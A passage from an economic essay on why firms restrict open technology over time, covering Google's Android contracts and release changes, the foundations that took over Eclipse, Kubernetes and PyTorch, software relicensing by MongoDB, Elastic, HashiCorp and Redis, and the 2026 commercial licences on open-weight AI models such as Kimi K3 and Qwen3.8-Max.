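Google defended its ban on forks as protection against fragmentation, a real problem for programmers in which apps written for one version of Android fail on another. The Commission replied that Google could have set technical requirements for devices with Google's apps without controlling what else a manufacturer sold, which seems hard to dispute. It also found no credible evidence that forks would suffer technical failures or fail to support apps.

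The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, though it did not object to Android's open-source model. In 2022, a lower court annulled the part of the decision about certain revenue-sharing deals and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026, Europe's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dismissed Google's appeal (*the Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026) and upheld the finding that the fork restrictions were liable to strengthen Google's dominant position.

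By then, Google had changed its contracts in Europe. *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs*, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2025), describes the newer terms. Manufacturers that want to use the Android name must still keep to Google's baseline version. They pay a fee per device for a bundle of Google apps, and they can license Search and Chrome separately. They don't have to display Search and Chrome prominently, but Google pays them if they do.

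In 2024, these payments equaled or exceeded the app fees for each of the five largest Android manufacturers in the UK, which accounted for about 75% of Android phones there. Google also shared revenue with all five. A manufacturer can now turn down prominent placement and keep the Play Store, but it would give up a lot of money.

Android has served its original purpose well. By 2018, it ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's search engine. A gap that large suggests that preinstalling a search engine gives it a big advantage, even if people who bought Windows phones may have already preferred Microsoft's products.

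#### Private development and fewer source releases

Google had always developed most of Android privately, but it worked on some parts in public, such as the Bluetooth software. In March 2025, it moved all development to internal branches, which are working copies of the code that only Google and companies licensed to use its apps can see. Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025) attributes the move to the time engineers spent reconciling the public and internal copies, which had diverged. For example, a new accessibility setting caused a conflict because one copy had a longer list of settings than the other.

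The explanation is believable, but Google could also have solved the problem by doing all the work in public. Outsiders can no longer follow changes as they happen, and those without a Google licence work from code that is weeks or months old. They can still propose changes, but only to a released version, according to the Android Open Source Project's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)*.

In January 2026, Google also cut its Android source code releases from four a year to two. It had usually published the code within days of updating its own Pixel phones. A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the change would simplify development and make the code more stable, and that monthly security patches would continue (*Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, 2026).

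The effects appeared that September, when Pixel phones received an update with new programming interfaces that were missing from the public code. GrapheneOS (2026), a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, called it the first such case since Honeycomb. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start*, compared this with Google's list of changes, which showed one new package of interfaces and changes to sixteen others. GrapheneOS also said that some of the Pixel security fixes were for standard Android code, and that other manufacturers would not get them until December.

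Google published the missing code in early December, along with the code for a later update. The next full release should come in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026). A new interface can therefore be exclusive to Pixel phones for months before other companies get the code.

GrapheneOS has made the more serious allegation that Google questioned phone makers about working with the project and threatened their app licences. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, attributes this claim only to GrapheneOS.

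Google kept releasing Android under the same licence throughout. Regulators have reversed some of the tightening. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to 11 Android features as its own services have.

### Comparing the triggers and the results

| Platform | Time to first reclosing | Likely trigger | What outsiders could use instead | Result for the firm that closed it |
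|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC | 5 years 8 months | Profit lost to imitators | The old bus, then EISA | Rivals ignored the new bus |
| OpenSolaris | 5 years 2 months | New owner | Linux or illumos | Some support income, but continued decline |
| Symbian | 10 months | Other manufacturers left | Android | Nokia abandoned the platform |
| Android | 2 years 5 months, temporarily | Race with Apple; dominance may explain later steps | Forks without the Play Store | Kept most manufacturers, but paid a large fine |

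The trade-off in the earlier worked example helps explain why the firms closed their platforms in different ways. IBM lost more and more to rivals, until they were taking much of the market. Nokia never earned the extra profit on phones. Oracle could earn more from customers who already depended on Solaris than from attracting new ones.

Google is different because a free Android still brings it search revenue. It would lose a lot if manufacturers left, so it has kept publishing the code while tightening its control of the apps, contracts and release timing. A firm that still profits from openness has reason to tighten control in this way, but it may stop open releases once they are no longer profitable.

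Habibi's theory that a firm closes when it is far ahead of the free alternative only partly fits these cases. Oracle and Nokia closed platforms that were losing to free competitors, even though under the theory they had little to lose by staying open. The theory doesn't account for the cost of running a public project or the possibility that a firm will abandon the technology. An AI developer that falls behind might therefore stop publishing too, even though it has little to protect.

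Google's tightening probably worked because phone makers needed the Play Store and could get it only from Google. IBM's rivals, by contrast, could buy or build every important part of a PC. In China, where Google's services are mostly unavailable, manufacturers sell Android phones without them. This suggests that the Play Store, more than Android's code, keeps manufacturers elsewhere tied to Google, though the comparison is imperfect because Chinese manufacturers had little choice.

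Timing is another possible explanation. Google had its contracts in place while the smartphone market was still forming, whereas IBM waited until its imitators were large enough to set a standard together. Android was also free and good, so manufacturers might have stayed with it under looser terms. The European courts held that Google had not shown that quality or user preferences alone explained people's behaviour, but they did not establish how much the restrictions added. Four famous cases are not enough to separate these explanations, and other closings may have succeeded with less attention.

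Google has not kept control of everything it opened. It handed Kubernetes, its software for running programs across many servers, to a foundation. Nokia also put Symbian under a foundation, but that gave outsiders little protection once the other large manufacturers had left and only Nokia was still willing to pay for development.

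## Does openness last longer when the firm gives up control?

IBM opened Eclipse, Google opened Kubernetes and Meta opened PyTorch, and each firm later moved its technology to an independent nonprofit. All three technologies are still open, Eclipse 22 years after the move, and none of the firms could easily close them now. But the firms chose what to hand over, and they may have picked technologies they had little reason to close anyway.

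### What the sponsors gave up and what they kept

Eclipse is a program in which programmers write and test software. IBM released it as open source in November 2001 with $40 million worth of its own code, according to *Eclipse Europa* in Dr. Dobb's. Other software companies joined a consortium to support it, but one participant told Karp and O'Mahony that some large firms refused to be "part of something that IBM controls" (*Competing on a Common Platform*, 2016).

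In early 2004, Eclipse became a nonprofit with its own staff. Eclipse (2004) announced that large corporate members would get seats on the board, and that smaller companies and project leaders would elect representatives. The foundation also took over the Eclipse name. IBM kept one seat, alongside firms such as HP, Intel and SAP, and promised to keep investing. It still had a lot of influence through its programmers. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, cite earlier research showing that IBM dominated Eclipse projects long after it set up the foundation.

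Google released Kubernetes as open source in June 2014. In July 2015, it announced that it would give the project to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which now owns the trademark. Contributors elect a steering committee, and its rules limit how many seats one company's employees can hold. Google kept its paid service for running Kubernetes, as well as Borg, the internal system that inspired Kubernetes.

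PyTorch is a software library for building and training neural networks. Researchers at Meta began it in 2016, and the company moved it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. The Linux Foundation received the trademarks, and a board of member companies took charge of the budget and the brand (Linux Foundation, *The PyTorch Foundation Charter*, 2022). The board has no say over licences or technical rules. Individual maintainers kept control of technical decisions (PyTorch, 2022), and Meta promised to keep investing (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation*, 2022).

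Meta also gave up its votes slowly. In the first year, it had 1.2 times as many votes as all the other board members together, or about 55% of the total. *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2025), an amended version, kept the original timetable. That timetable cut Meta's share to about 44% in the third year and gave it one vote, like every other board member, from September 2025. Neither version sets a special share for the second year.

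### Why control matters when the code is already free

Other companies could already use PyTorch for free, but the transfer of control could still reduce hold-up, the risk that a controlling firm worsens its terms after others have made investments that are useful only with its technology. No contract can cover everything that might happen later, so the firm with the right to decide gains bargaining power once others have invested. Companies that foresee this may invest too little.

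Suppose a chip maker could earn $16 million from extra sales by spending $10 million to make PyTorch run well on its chips. After the chip maker has spent the money, Meta could threaten to drop support for the chips unless it gets a share of the earnings. If the two firms split the $16 million equally, the chip maker receives $8 million and loses $2 million. A chip maker that expects this won't do the work, even though the work would earn more than it costs.

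A company that builds an app with PyTorch is safer. Suppose it makes the same $10 million investment for the same $16 million return, but would still earn $12 million if it fell out with Meta, because the licence lets it keep using the code. The firms then bargain over only the other $4 million. If they split that equally, the app company receives $14 million, a profit of $4 million. Giving up control should therefore attract more new work from chip makers than from app developers. It also gives the sponsor less reason to invest, so total investment could rise or fall.

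### What happened after Meta handed over PyTorch

Yue and Nagle (2025) tested these predictions in *Igniting Innovation*, using data on 4,138 people who contributed code to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles. Meta's employees were about a third of the contributors but made more than 70% of the code changes.

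The researchers recorded whether each person had contributed any code each month. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because some companies heard about the plan before Meta announced it. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Their main comparison group was people with no known company employer, whom the move should have affected less.

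The table shows the average share of each group that contributed in a given month, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Group | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that outside companies' participation rose by about 25%, but they divide the increase by the later level. Dividing by the earlier level, as is usual, gives a rise of about 35%. Outside companies gained 3.1 percentage points more than people with no known company, but the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

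After the announcement, Meta's participation fell sharply from its peak during the transition, but only to about its earlier average. The fall relative to participation by people with no known company is statistically significant if the comparison starts in April 2021, but not if it starts in April 2020. Nagle (2024) described the decrease as "significant" in an earlier summary, while the 2025 draft calls it small.

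The result for chip makers is much stronger. Their participation roughly doubled, while participation by app developers and cloud companies fell slightly. The hold-up account predicts this pattern.

One rival explanation is the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, which gave chip makers more reason to work on AI software of any kind. To test this, Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar library that Google still controlled. Participation in TensorFlow fell among both chip makers and other outside companies, and the gap between them changed little. The gap moved in the chip makers' favour by 9.8 percentage points more on PyTorch than on TensorFlow, a difference that a general boom doesn't explain.

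The researchers also asked whether chip makers were just taking over work that Meta had dropped. They divided the code into 158 parts and found that outside companies tended to contribute more where Meta also contributed more, the opposite of what we would expect if chip makers were only replacing Meta's work.

Nvidia was the only chip maker whose participation fell. Yue and Nagle suggest that it had less to fear from Meta because it already had influence over PyTorch and its chips were too popular to drop. This explanation fits the theory, but they offered it as speculation after seeing the result.

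### What the PyTorch study cannot show

The study covers only one change of governance, and chip makers had other reasons to work on PyTorch. It was already more popular than TensorFlow among researchers, so a company that wanted to sell them chips needed to support it, whoever governed it. The comparison with TensorFlow can't rule out this explanation, because PyTorch's growing lead would draw chip makers only to PyTorch. PyTorch 2.0, announced in December 2022, also included a new compiler, which may have given chip makers more work to do.

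Meta had a majority of the board's votes for almost all of the period after the move that Yue and Nagle studied, though they treat the move as the end of Meta's power to set PyTorch's direction alone. The board did not make technical decisions. Citing the project's documentation, Yue and Nagle also report that only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes, and that this was still true in July 2024.

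The hold-up account is still consistent with this, because it concerns what companies expect in the future. The charter specified when Meta would lose its extra votes, and changing that required two-thirds of the board's votes and the Linux Foundation's approval. A chip maker planning several years ahead could reasonably have started work at once. But the publicity around the announcement might also have prompted it to start, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations.

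The Linux Foundation took technical control of only PyTorch's main repository, but the study covers dozens of related ones. If the loss of Meta's control brought in the chip makers, the effect should be strongest in the main repository. Instead, the 9.8-point difference shrinks to 6.3 points there and is only weakly significant, and the effect on the number of code changes is no longer significant. Yue and Nagle nonetheless consider the results equivalent. Almost all of Google's work went into a separate repository that adapts PyTorch to Google's own chips.

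Based on the study, chip makers likely became much more active on PyTorch around the time of the move, and it is fairly plausible that the move was one reason. Nagle's research group receives funding from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the study's design or analysis.

Research on Eclipse supports the same conclusion. O'Mahony and Karp (2022), in *From proprietary to collective governance*, followed the project through four forms of governance. Companies participated more as access opened, but less when it became unclear who was leading. Outside firms began to lead projects only under collective governance. This suggests that outside firms need clear rules for making decisions, as well as a sponsor that steps back, before they take over. O'Mahony and Karp also found that firms remained guarded and that some participated in ways that weakened the platform. The 40 interviews described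 in the 2016 version of their work began in autumn 2004, after IBM had given up control, so later events may have affected how participants remembered the earlier years.

### Do foundations keep technology open?

More participation may help a project stay open longer, though the two are not the same. A project with many contributors depends less on its sponsor's money. A foundation can also make closing harder. The licences of Eclipse, Kubernetes and PyTorch all allow a company to build a closed product from the code, so IBM, Google or Meta could still do that, but the company would have to use another name and persuade users to switch.

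NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, shows how giving up control can keep a technology open. Its main developer, Synadia, gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in 2018. In April 2025, Synadia tried to take back the project's website and code repository and planned to put future versions under the Business Source License. The foundation refused, and a week later Synadia agreed to leave NATS with the foundation under its open licence and to hand over the trademark registrations, which it had never transferred. NATS is better evidence than the survival of Eclipse because its sponsor wanted to close the technology. The dispute also shows why a firm should transfer the trademark at the start.

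The larger difficulty is selection, because firms may hand over only the projects they no longer need to control. Yue and Nagle themselves suspect that control of PyTorch had become less valuable to Meta by 2022. Riehle (2015) noted that putting a platform under a consortium makes the platform more trustworthy but stops it from setting its sponsor apart from competitors. A firm that relies on a technology to stand out therefore has a reason to keep control of it.

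If firms tend to give up control of a project once they have little left to gain from it, projects in foundations would stay open longer even if the foundations did nothing. Google gave a foundation control of Kubernetes, which helped it compete with Amazon in cloud computing, but kept control of Android, which protects its search revenue. Meta released LLaMA five months after handing PyTorch to a foundation, but kept the right to decide whether to release each later model. In 2019, Google declined to give Istio, which manages traffic between programs, to a foundation, then changed its mind in 2022.

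Moving a project to a foundation is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep it open. TensorFlow has been open since 2015 under Google's control, while Symbian closed within a year after a foundation released it. A fair test would compare projects that moved to foundations with projects that did not but were equally valuable to their sponsors. No such comparison seems to exist.

Selection matters less if the goal is only to predict what a firm will do. A firm that gives up a trademark and its board majority probably doesn't plan to close the technology, whether or not the foundation could stop it. But a government that pressed firms to hand over technologies they wanted to control could not expect those technologies to stay open as reliably, because the firms would have more reason to resist or to stop investing.

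### What a foundation for a model line would need

No leading AI developer seems to have given an independent body comparable control over its most capable models. Developers have instead handed over supporting technology. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts vLLM, which runs models efficiently, and DeepSpeed, which helps train them. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Linux Foundation its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, but kept its Claude models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its OLMo models, but it built them itself, so no company gave up control of them.

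To make the next version of a model, a foundation set up like PyTorch's would also need the training code, the data or the legal right to use them, and people who know how to run the training. Above all, it would need someone committed to paying for computing power. PyTorch can improve through thousands of small contributions, but a new flagship model needs a very large amount of money at once. If the original developer remained the only source of that money, it could end the line by withdrawing, as Nokia did with Symbian.

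The foundation would also have to decide when to publish, and the developer could not hold a majority of the votes. The foundation would need the power to refuse to publish on safety grounds, since nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

Few developers would give up that much control over their most valuable product. A contract like the one between KDE and Trolltech would require less. The developer could deposit the weights of each flagship model with an independent body, which could publish them if the developer released no open model for a set period. Outsiders would be sure of getting the last deposited model, but not a better one. The developer would lose some of its freedom to stop releasing open models, so it would probably agree only if the promise persuaded other companies, such as chip makers, to invest in its models.

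## Why do developers add licence restrictions after years of openness?

MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each built a business on a popular open-source product it controlled. Each later changed the licence, mainly to stop other companies from selling the software as a service. In 2026, several Chinese AI developers put similar restrictions on their open-weight models. The software companies waited at least nine years to add restrictions, while some of the AI developers waited only one to three.

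### Four software companies change their terms

| Software | Opened | Restricted | Licence change | Stated reason | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | February 2009 | October 2018 | Affero GPL to Server Side Public License | Large cloud companies profited and gave nothing back | 9 years 8 months |
| Elasticsearch, Elastic's search engine | February 2010 | January 2021 | Apache 2.0 to a choice of the Server Side Public License or Elastic's own licence | Amazon sold it as a service and, Elastic said, misused its name | 10 years 11 months |
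| Terraform, from HashiCorp | July 2014 | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License to Business Source License | Vendors sold the open code without contributing much | 9 years 1 month |
| Redis | 2009 | March 2024 | BSD to a choice of the Server Side Public License or Redis's own licence | Most commercial sales went through large cloud companies | About 15 years |

GitHub's *What's up with these new not-open source licenses?* explains why cloud hosting hurt companies that gave away a core product to find future customers. These companies sold add-ons, support or a commercial licence to some of the people who adopted the product. But many businesses prefer to buy all their computing from one company. Once a cloud company offered the same software as a service, it dealt with the users first, and the original developer had fewer chances to sell them anything.

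HashiCorp's case is a little different because its closest competitors were start-ups that sold services around Terraform. HashiCorp described the large cloud companies as partners.

The four companies were much younger than IBM and Google were when those two tightened their platforms. MongoDB was founded in 2007, Redis in 2011, and Elastic and HashiCorp in 2012. They also had no other large business that free software could help. Google can give Android away because people use it to search, but MongoDB made its money from its database. When a cloud company took a hosting customer, MongoDB had little else to sell that customer.

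### What the two software licences require

MongoDB's old licence, the Affero GPL, already required companies that let people use a modified version over a network to offer them the modified source code. Companies could still keep the rest of their systems private.

The Server Side Public License, which MongoDB wrote in 2018, goes much further. Anyone who offers the software as a service must publish the source code of all the programs that run the service, including those for management, monitoring, backup and storage, so that a user could run the same service. A large cloud company would therefore have to release the code of internal systems that also support its other products, and perhaps code it has no right to publish. In practice, it has to buy a commercial licence or stop offering the software. MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence but withdrew the request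 in 2019, and the Initiative later said the licence was not open source.

The Business Source License, which came from the database company MariaDB, is a template that each vendor completes. Its standard text allows people to copy and change the code but not to use it in production. Vendors can add exceptions, as HashiCorp did for uses that don't compete with it. They also choose when each version becomes open source, at most four years after publication, whereas the Server Side Public License sets no such date.

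Neither licence has a size threshold, so a two-person start-up faces the same restriction as Amazon.

### Did the restrictions pay off?

There is little sign that relicensing made these companies grow faster. MongoDB's revenue rose by 61% in the financial year in which it changed its licence and by 58% in the next. Elastic's rose by 42% in both years. HashiCorp's growth fell from 48% in the year before its licence change to 23% in the year of the change, although it had begun to slow before the change in August 2023. In 2024, Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk compared the results of several listed companies before and after such changes and found no clear link with faster revenue growth or a higher company value.

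These comparisons can't show what would have happened under the old licences. A restriction that only stopped a company from losing customers would not produce a visible jump in revenue. Still, if cloud hosts had been taking a large part of these companies' sales, revenue growth should have sped up somewhat after the change.

Elastic and Redis later returned part of the way to open source, but MongoDB and HashiCorp did not. Elastic added the Affero GPL as a third licence option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025 with version 8. Users can now choose an open-source licence for both products, but it is stricter than the original Apache and BSD licences, which let companies keep their changes private.

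Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the restriction had worked because Amazon had put its effort into its own fork and customers were less confused about whose product was whose. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said his company's change had also achieved its aim, since Amazon and Google now maintained a fork, but had damaged relations with Redis's community. By the time the two companies reopened their code, the largest cloud providers hosting it against their wishes had moved to forks, so the companies had much less to lose by reopening than they would have had a few years earlier.

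### What the open-weight licences of 2026 say

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The licence, which appears in full in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, begins like a permissive open-source licence, letting anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model. It then adds a condition for companies that offer model hosting, or "Model as a Service". The licence defines this as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

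This definition of a model host excludes companies that build K3 into a finished product, such as a tool for summarising contracts, and companies that only pass requests on to a host. Purely internal use is free at any size. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3".

That display rule was Moonshot's only addition to the permissive MIT licence for its previous generation, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Willison (2026) quotes the earlier wording in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. In about a year, Moonshot went from asking large users for credit to asking large hosts for a contract.

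Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold but covers more kinds of business. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares its terms with those of other developers. Model hosts need a separate licence once their group revenue passes $50 million, and so do companies that sell an "AI Work Assistant", which mainly means a coding or office product. Alibaba names its own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. Translation and shopping tools are exempt. Alibaba seems willing to let others build on its best model for free as long as they don't compete with the products it wants to sell.

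According to Qwen, the downloadable model also handles only text, while the version Alibaba hosts accepts images and has built-in tools. A customer may therefore have a reason to pay Alibaba even if another company offers the open model for less. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B with its full capabilities under Apache 2.0.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, imposed the strictest terms and then partly relaxed them. Its licence for M2.7, released in April 2026, prohibited all commercial use without written permission. Two months later, the licence for M3 required permission only for products with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Smaller commercial users have to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once. Some users thanked MiniMax for listening to their complaints, but some developers still found its definition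 of commercial use unclear.

| Model | Who needs separate permission | Revenue that counts | Smaller commercial users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Model hosts above $20 million | The whole group's, over any 12 months | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and makers of work assistants above $50 million | The whole group's, over any 12 months | Free |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users | None | Also need permission |
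| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users above $20 million | The relevant product's, per year | Free, with a label and a notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts above $10 billion, which must pass a safety review | The whole group's, over 12 months | Free |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody | None | Free |

Which revenue a licence counts can matter as much as the threshold. A large manufacturer that launched a small app on MiniMax M3 would count only the app's revenue. If it began hosting Kimi K3, it would have to count all its revenue, including machine sales.

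Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Meta did not say in its announcement where free use ends. It has restricted very large companies before. The licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Some restrictions have little to do with hosting income. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has a $10 billion threshold that affects only the largest cloud companies. Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* concludes that Zhipu added the clause for safety rather than to collect fees. MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its H3 video model. According to the news outlet Huxiu, the company attributed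 the American exclusion to copyright lawsuits from Hollywood studios and the others to changing regulation.

Alibaba and Zhipu also loosened their licences before tightening them. Alibaba's first Qwen licence, in 2023, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission. Zhipu limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research and made companies register to use the next two. Both later adopted standard open-source licences for many models, then tightened the terms for their flagships in 2026. They may have needed users most when their models were less well known.

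Alibaba tightened its terms again within weeks. The licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model released on 26 August, has no revenue threshold, so every model host and work-assistant company needs permission before using the model commercially.

### Who has to pay under the Kimi K3 clause?

Whether a company needs an agreement with Moonshot to host K3 depends on its type of business and the size of its whole group, not on how much it earns from Kimi. A start-up with no parent company that earned $19 million over the past year, all from hosting open models, could host K3 without asking or paying Moonshot. A cloud company with revenue of $100 billion would need an agreement before its first K3 sale. 虎嗅网 uses a similar pair of examples to explain the clause.

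The start-up could end up worse off if it grows. Suppose its revenue rises by $2 million to $21 million, of which $10 million comes from K3, and Moonshot asks for 30% of the K3 sales. The start-up would owe $3 million a year, more than the sales it gained. It might do better to drop K3 or stay below the threshold. The licence doesn't set a fee, so Moonshot could avoid this problem by asking smaller hosts for less. A start-up could also cross the threshold immediately if a larger company bought it, since the buyer's revenue would count.

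The cloud company's profit depends heavily on how the contract defines revenue. China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) points out that Moonshot could take its share before or after computing costs are deducted. If the cloud company sold $200 million of access to K3 and spent $120 million running it, a 30% share of sales would cost it $60 million and leave $20 million. A 30% share of what remains after computing costs would cost it $24 million and leave $56 million. The cloud company might accept even the worse deal if K3 customers also bought storage and other services.

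The clause also covers more than hosting, because a company with a large business hosting other developers' models needs an agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. Read literally, this includes selling a finished product, which a company without a hosting business could do freely. But the licence exempts anyone who gets K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners, so a cloud company could avoid needing its own agreement by getting K3 that way.

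Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. That seems right for American cloud companies. But 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent company selling access to models, had total revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. The clause mainly affects the cloud businesses of large technology groups in China.

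### Moonshot's talks with the cloud companies

In August 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their platforms, according to China Economic Review's summary of the report, *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). It had outlined the same terms to other major customers.

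The companies had not agreed how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see or how to check usage, which is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Large cloud companies often sell many products under one discounted annual contract, as 腾讯科技 explains, so it may be unclear how much of a customer's bill is for K3. Moonshot needs reliable usage figures to collect its share, but the cloud companies have to protect their customers' data.

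Amazon reached a deal first. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, by 21 September. Amazon shares revenue with Moonshot based on customers' use of the model, and Alibaba Cloud has a similar arrangement. The companies did not disclose the percentage. Microsoft and Google do not seem to have announced agreements, but Azure customers could already use K3 on Microsoft's platform through Fireworks, a smaller hosting company (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

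Moonshot had already signed with smaller companies. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement in July. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a paid partnership that includes help running K3 efficiently and early access to Moonshot's next models. Hosts may therefore be paying partly for services that don't come with the weights.

The 30% share may not become normal. An investor interviewed by 中国新闻周刊 thought it was an opening offer that large cloud companies would negotiate down, since they have plenty of other models to sell. But even a smaller share could matter to Moonshot. In a hypothetical example from 腾讯科技, a 20% share of $1 billion in hosted sales would bring in $200 million a year. Moonshot's total annualised revenue had just passed $300 million in mid-June, according to *免费的代价*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site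 TMTPost (钛媒体).

### Keeping the licence permissive and raising prices

To earn more from an open model, DeepSeek raised its hosting prices instead of restricting the licence. On 13 August 2026, it published new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets any company host the model without asking or paying. The same day, it announced higher prices for its own hosted service, including a rise from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million output tokens at peak times.

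This strategy works if competitors can't run the model as cheaply. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that other hosts could not match its costs. However, 虎嗅网 notes that the price rise gives those hosts more room to make a profit. The increase from 6 to 20 yuan might allow some hosts to do well that couldn't compete before.

Zhipu provides some evidence that customers will pay more for a hosted open model. It raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of its service still grew by 400%. Demand for AI was growing quickly, so the growth in use doesn't show that customers were indifferent to price. Tencent and StepFun, another Chinese developer, also released recent models under Apache 2.0, which has no revenue threshold.

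钛媒体 argues that a developer's sources of income explain its choice of licence. Zhipu earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its platform and hosted models, so it could release its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash model under a permissive licence because wider use would bring customers back to its own service. Moonshot, on this view, relies on outside hosts and has to charge them through the licence. But 钛媒体 also puts hosted access at more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue, so the two companies' sources of income look rather similar.

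A shortage of computing power may be a better explanation for Moonshot's terms. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power. A developer that can't serve all its customers loses less when other companies host its model, but has more reason to ask those companies for a share of what they earn. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers can run it themselves and most have to use a host.

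### How close is the parallel?

The AI developers have a somewhat stronger complaint than the software companies did. Redis objected to cloud companies profiting from its work, but Amazon and Alibaba employees were on the small team that led Redis's development. A company that hosts K3 may improve the software that runs the model and introduce it to new customers, but it did not help pay for K3's training.

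The shorter wait in AI probably reflects the market more than the developers' patience. When MongoDB and Redis appeared in 2009, cloud companies had barely begun to sell databases as a service, and hosting took years to threaten the database developers' income. By the time Moonshot released K3, specialised companies were ready to host a new model on the day its weights came out. A forecast based on the nine to fifteen years that software developers waited would therefore have been far too long for AI.

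The model licences also restrict small competitors less. Neither software licence lets a start-up with $19 million in revenue sell a competing hosted version under its standard terms, whereas Moonshot lets it host K3 for free. Moonshot loses little because small hosts have few sales to share, and they help spread the model. MiniMax M2.7's licence was the clear exception, and MiniMax abandoned that approach within two months.

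Both kinds of restriction can exclude hosts, but they can also lead hosts to pay. Alibaba Cloud signed a licence with MongoDB in 2019, while Amazon built its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB. Microsoft made an agreement with Redis in 2024, while Amazon and Google supported the fork. A host that rejects Moonshot's terms has no earlier, permissively licensed version of K3 to fork, but it can offer another developer's model. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) expects Moonshot's bargaining power to fall if a cheaper model with a looser licence catches up, which could take only a few months.

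A company may sometimes release a flagship model's weights only because it can restrict hosting. In the earlier worked example, the company closed its second model because opening it would bring in $370 million and closing it $400 million. If the company could collect more than $30 million in licence fees from other hosts without driving them away, opening the model would earn more. Alibaba's release fits this reasoning. The company had never published the weights of a Max model before Qwen3.8, so even with the restrictions, outsiders gained more access to its flagship than before. Moonshot's terms for K3, by contrast, took away rights that large hosts had with K2.

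## How long has openness lasted among AI developers?

Most AI developers that once published the weights of their best models later withheld a better one. Mistral did so eleven weeks after its first open release, OpenAI after two years and Meta after just over three. All three published weights again, Meta within months and OpenAI after more than five years. DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept their flagship models open so far.

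The table covers language models only and ignores differences between licences.

| Developer | Period | Flagship's weights | Other models with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2018 to June 2020 | Open, except for nine months in 2019 | Smaller versions of GPT-2 |
| OpenAI | Since June 2020 | Closed | gpt-oss |
| Meta | February 2023 to April 2026 | Open | Smaller Llama models |
| Meta | Since April 2026 | Closed | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open |
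| Alibaba | April to September 2025 | Open | Smaller Qwen models |
| Alibaba | September 2025 to August 2026 | Closed | Smaller Qwen models |
| Alibaba | Since August 2026 | Open | Smaller Qwen models |
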